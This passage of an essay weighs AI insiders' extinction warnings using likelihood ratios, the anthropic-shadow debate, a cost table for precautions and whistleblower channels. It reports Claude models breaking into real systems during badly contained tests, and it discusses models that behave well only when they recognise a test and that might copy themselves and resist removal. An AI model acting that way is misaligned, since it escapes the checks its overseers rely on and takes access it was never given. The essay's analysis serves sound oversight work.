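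| Christiano: a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year | Nobody yet | Happened if, by 16 November 2027, AI beats experts at almost all work done on a computer |

The last result alone could not show whether one in three was a good estimate, but it would be useful alongside his other forecasts.

Testing whether models want to escape control is much harder than testing a company's security. Coxon and Christiano pointed out that models can recognise a test. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test produces the same result as one that always behaves well, so a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A failure is more informative, because a model trying to look safe would avoid it.

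### What security experts see in the same incidents

The Hugging Face breach helped persuade Coxon to speak out. Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents in July, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It found a fourth by September. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) asked security specialists about these events. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said that they had "generally been security incidents". He declined to predict the future and agreed that alignment looked harder than his own work. But if the immediate problem was AI accessing systems it shouldn't, he thought better security practice was a more attainable place to start.

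Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed in a way that helps both sides. In July it called them more a failure of operations than of alignment. In September it concluded that the faulty tests had given the models the opportunity, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it. A security expert can fix the tests, but Hubinger's team has to explain why the models acted as they did.

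The incidents are therefore weak evidence about extinction. Suppose breaches like these had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if AI were on course to escape control, and a 60 per cent chance if it were merely powerful and badly contained. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a probability of 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. The breaches are much stronger evidence that the companies contained their AI poorly, which is the problem Dinaburg wants them to fix.

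His approach has a limit. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, told Hall that existing defences developed against human attackers, and that thousands of AI agents working together may eventually find a way through. Recorded incidents are also a poor guide to the largest possible loss, though they are a good guide to the first precautions. A policy based only on them assumes that the worst incident will leave time to learn from it. The foam that fell from space shuttles before the Columbia disaster gave NASA that time, but NASA did not learn enough.

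Some critics dismiss the danger altogether. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the claim of approaching extinction "absolutely preposterous". This dismissal is also a forecast, and it has no probability or date.

### Do colleagues who agree have separate evidence?

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's 2024 resignation. paddo attributes the difference to the people inside the companies who backed Coxon. Besides Hubinger, they included Marks and Joe Benton at Anthropic, who called Coxon's account broadly accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", which falls short of agreeing with Coxon.

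The value of this support depends on the claim. Coxon said that people at these companies fear extinction, and each colleague who confirms having that fear adds separate evidence. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which he was in a position to observe. Coxon was probably right on this point about Anthropic, though most of its staff have not spoken publicly and may disagree.

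Their support adds much less to the claim that the fear is justified. Anthropic's founders were already worried about these dangers, and the company attracts people who share the worry, so Hubinger and Marks would probably have agreed with Coxon even if he were wrong. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held because others have just done so. Beliefs revealed together may have had the same origin years before. Hamiel makes the point more rudely with his phrase "psychosis factory".

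As with the engineers at the dam, agreement among these insiders would be strong evidence if each had examined the danger separately, but little more than one opinion if all were repeating a single argument. Their case is somewhere in between. Amodei, Coxon and Robinson all cited the Hugging Face breach, which should count as one piece of evidence. Hubinger knows about unfinished alignment research, Robinson knows about launches, and Christiano has looked at security. These observations are separate, but they support different claims. None of the three has seen a superintelligent AI, so their agreement about what one would do comes from reasoning that any outsider can examine. Asking each of them to write down privately what they had observed and what they had only concluded would show how much of the evidence overlaps.

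### Warnings that nobody could live to confirm

Sceptics often reply that people have predicted the end of the world many times and always been wrong. Nobody would be left to record that a prediction of extinction had come true, but researchers disagree about what this implies.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). ("Anthropic" here comes from the Greek word for a human being and has nothing to do with the company.) They were concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Let P be the probability that such a disaster struck in some past period, and Q the probability that it would have prevented anyone from being here now. Among all the histories that leave somebody to look back, the share that include the disaster is

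P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ).

If a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone when it does, only about 1 per cent of surviving populations would have it in their past. Survivors who estimated the danger from their own history would usually put it far below 10 per cent. If the disaster always killed everyone, no survivors would find one in their record, however likely it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that the historical record makes the deadliest risks look too small.

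The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He argues that the record does not create a bias like survivorship bias, even though nobody could have observed the alternative, because survival is itself evidence. A prisoner who is still alive a minute after facing a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, although he could not have noticed anything if he had died. Similarly, people are more likely to have survived if the risk was low than if it was high.

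If the deadlines of ten extinction warnings have all passed, and each danger had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten was 35 per cent; at 1 per cent each, it was 90 per cent. On Thomas's view, survival is evidence for the lower risk by a ratio of 90 to 35, or about 2.6 to 1. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument treats survival as given, so it is certain under either risk and the ratio is 1.

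Thomas has the better argument, because ignoring one's own survival discards relevant evidence. But the argument gives the sceptics little support. Ten missed deadlines reduce a 50 per cent belief in the higher risk only to about 28 per cent, and few of the AI insiders' deadlines have passed. A quiet year would be almost no evidence against Christiano's 10 per cent, just as one safe shuttle flight was little evidence that the foam was harmless. Warnings that express certainty are easier to refute. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. If the story is accurate, that engineer was wrong.

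The dispute also matters less for smaller disasters, because many people survive to record them. If an AI escaped and caused a week of power cuts, newspapers would report it widely. Forecasts of such events are a fairer test of these insiders than their forecasts of extinction.

### A staged response to Christiano's warning

Christiano's figures are specific enough to work through to a decision. Suppose a government wants to know which precautions to take against an AI takeover in the next three years. The probability is the product of two estimates, the chance of superintelligence in that time and the chance of takeover if it arrives:

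- A sceptic might say 5 per cent and 4 per cent, which gives 0.2 per cent.
- Someone less sceptical might say 30 per cent and 10 per cent, which gives 3 per cent.
- Christiano's own figure, if development continues at full speed, is about 50 per cent.

Now assume that a takeover would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. Most people would put the damage from losing human control much higher, so this assumption favours doing less to reduce the risk. The costs and effects below are also assumptions, chosen to show the method. Each share is the additional part of the original risk that a step removes after the earlier steps have been taken.

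| Step | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect the companies' security and incident records | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Companies bring their security up to a standard that stops ordinary intruders | $10 billion | 2% | 0.5% |
| Companies stop improving training algorithms for six months | $500 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Governments ban more capable models for several years | $10 trillion | 50% | 20% |

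On these figures, even the sceptic should support the inspection. The less sceptical person should also support better security, but not the halt, and somebody who accepts Christiano's estimate should support all four steps. Better security may be worthwhile for the sceptic too, because companies have commercial reasons to stop thieves and would pay much of the cost anyway.

The inspectors should come from outside. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. That does not make Amodei insincere, but a company that sets its own pace can decide that it doesn't need to slow down.

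The government should start the security work before the inspection ends. If superintelligence could arrive within a year and the repairs take six to twelve months, waiting for the full report could leave too little time to finish them. Israel faced the same problem in deciding when to call up its reserves in 1973.

The least certain figures are the shares of the risk that each step removes. If the six-month halt removed 1 per cent of the risk instead of 10, its threshold would rise from 5 to 50 per cent. If the halt let a less careful developer take the lead, it could increase the risk, and no probability of danger would then justify it. A halt also delays benefits such as new medicines, and the $500 billion has to include the cost of that delay. A loss ten times as large would cut every threshold to a tenth, and someone who put the probability of danger at 3 per cent would then support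 even the ban.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a good reason to attach conditions to forecasts, as Christiano did, but not to withhold forecasts altogether. A government that knows only that the risk "depends on our choices" can't tell whether a $500 billion choice is worth making.

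Before the inspection begins, the government should also write down which findings would justify the next step. Someone whose estimate is 3 per cent might raise it above 5 if testers broke into both companies within a day, or if a model copied itself to an outside computer and resisted removal. They might lower it if inspectors found that the summer's breaches all came from the same careless test settings.

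### Keeping a record that people can judge later

People in 2030 will see the same quiet outcome whether these precautions work or the danger was never there. They will need documents to tell which was true, and public accounts already conflict. Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, but TechSpot says he moved there in July, at most ten weeks before he left. After the summer's breaches, Nolan reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training, while PBS reported that they were pausing some evaluations. Contracts and internal messages could settle both questions if the companies keep them.

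Summaries also lose information. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Its AI-generated summary says Hubinger echoed Coxon's concerns but omits his 10 per cent estimate and ten-year limit. A later historian with only that summary could not score Hubinger's forecast.

The record would be better if each person who gave a warning published a short list of dated predictions with probabilities, including some about events well short of extinction, and said what would change their mind. The companies could preserve test results, launch decisions and incident logs for ten years. Employees who disagree with the warnings should be able to add their own forecasts anonymously, so that the record does not come only from those who resigned.

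Some of the best evidence is confidential, and insiders need a lawful way to hand it to somebody who can check it. Three channels existed or were under discussion by December 2026:

| Channel | Whom it is for | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of the act | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
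| The EU AI Office's reporting tool | People with a professional connection to a company that provides AI models | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, which they can report anonymously | Opened in November 2025; legal protection from retaliation was due to follow on 2 August 2026 |
| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors throughout the country | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and serious dangers to the public | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

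SB 53 forbids developers from punishing covered employees who take such concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Robinson's old job and Hubinger's probably both meet the definition of a covered employee. Coxon's may not, since he worked on making models more capable rather than on managing their risks. Other Californian laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, which does not include racing towards superintelligence.

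The wording also favours specific warnings, such as a report that intruders can reach a company's most dangerous model. An employee's sincere belief that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade may not count as specific. Insiders therefore have a practical reason to separate what they have seen from what they expect.

The federal bill would cover more people, including contractors, and would bar companies from using contracts to make staff give up the bill's protections. That bar matters because of confidentiality agreements like those the "Right to Warn" letter criticized in 2024. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

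California may produce the first official count of AI insiders' warnings. From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised totals every year of the reports that covered employees have made. The totals would be much more useful if they also showed how many reports investigators had checked and how many they had confirmed, figures that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes for reactors.
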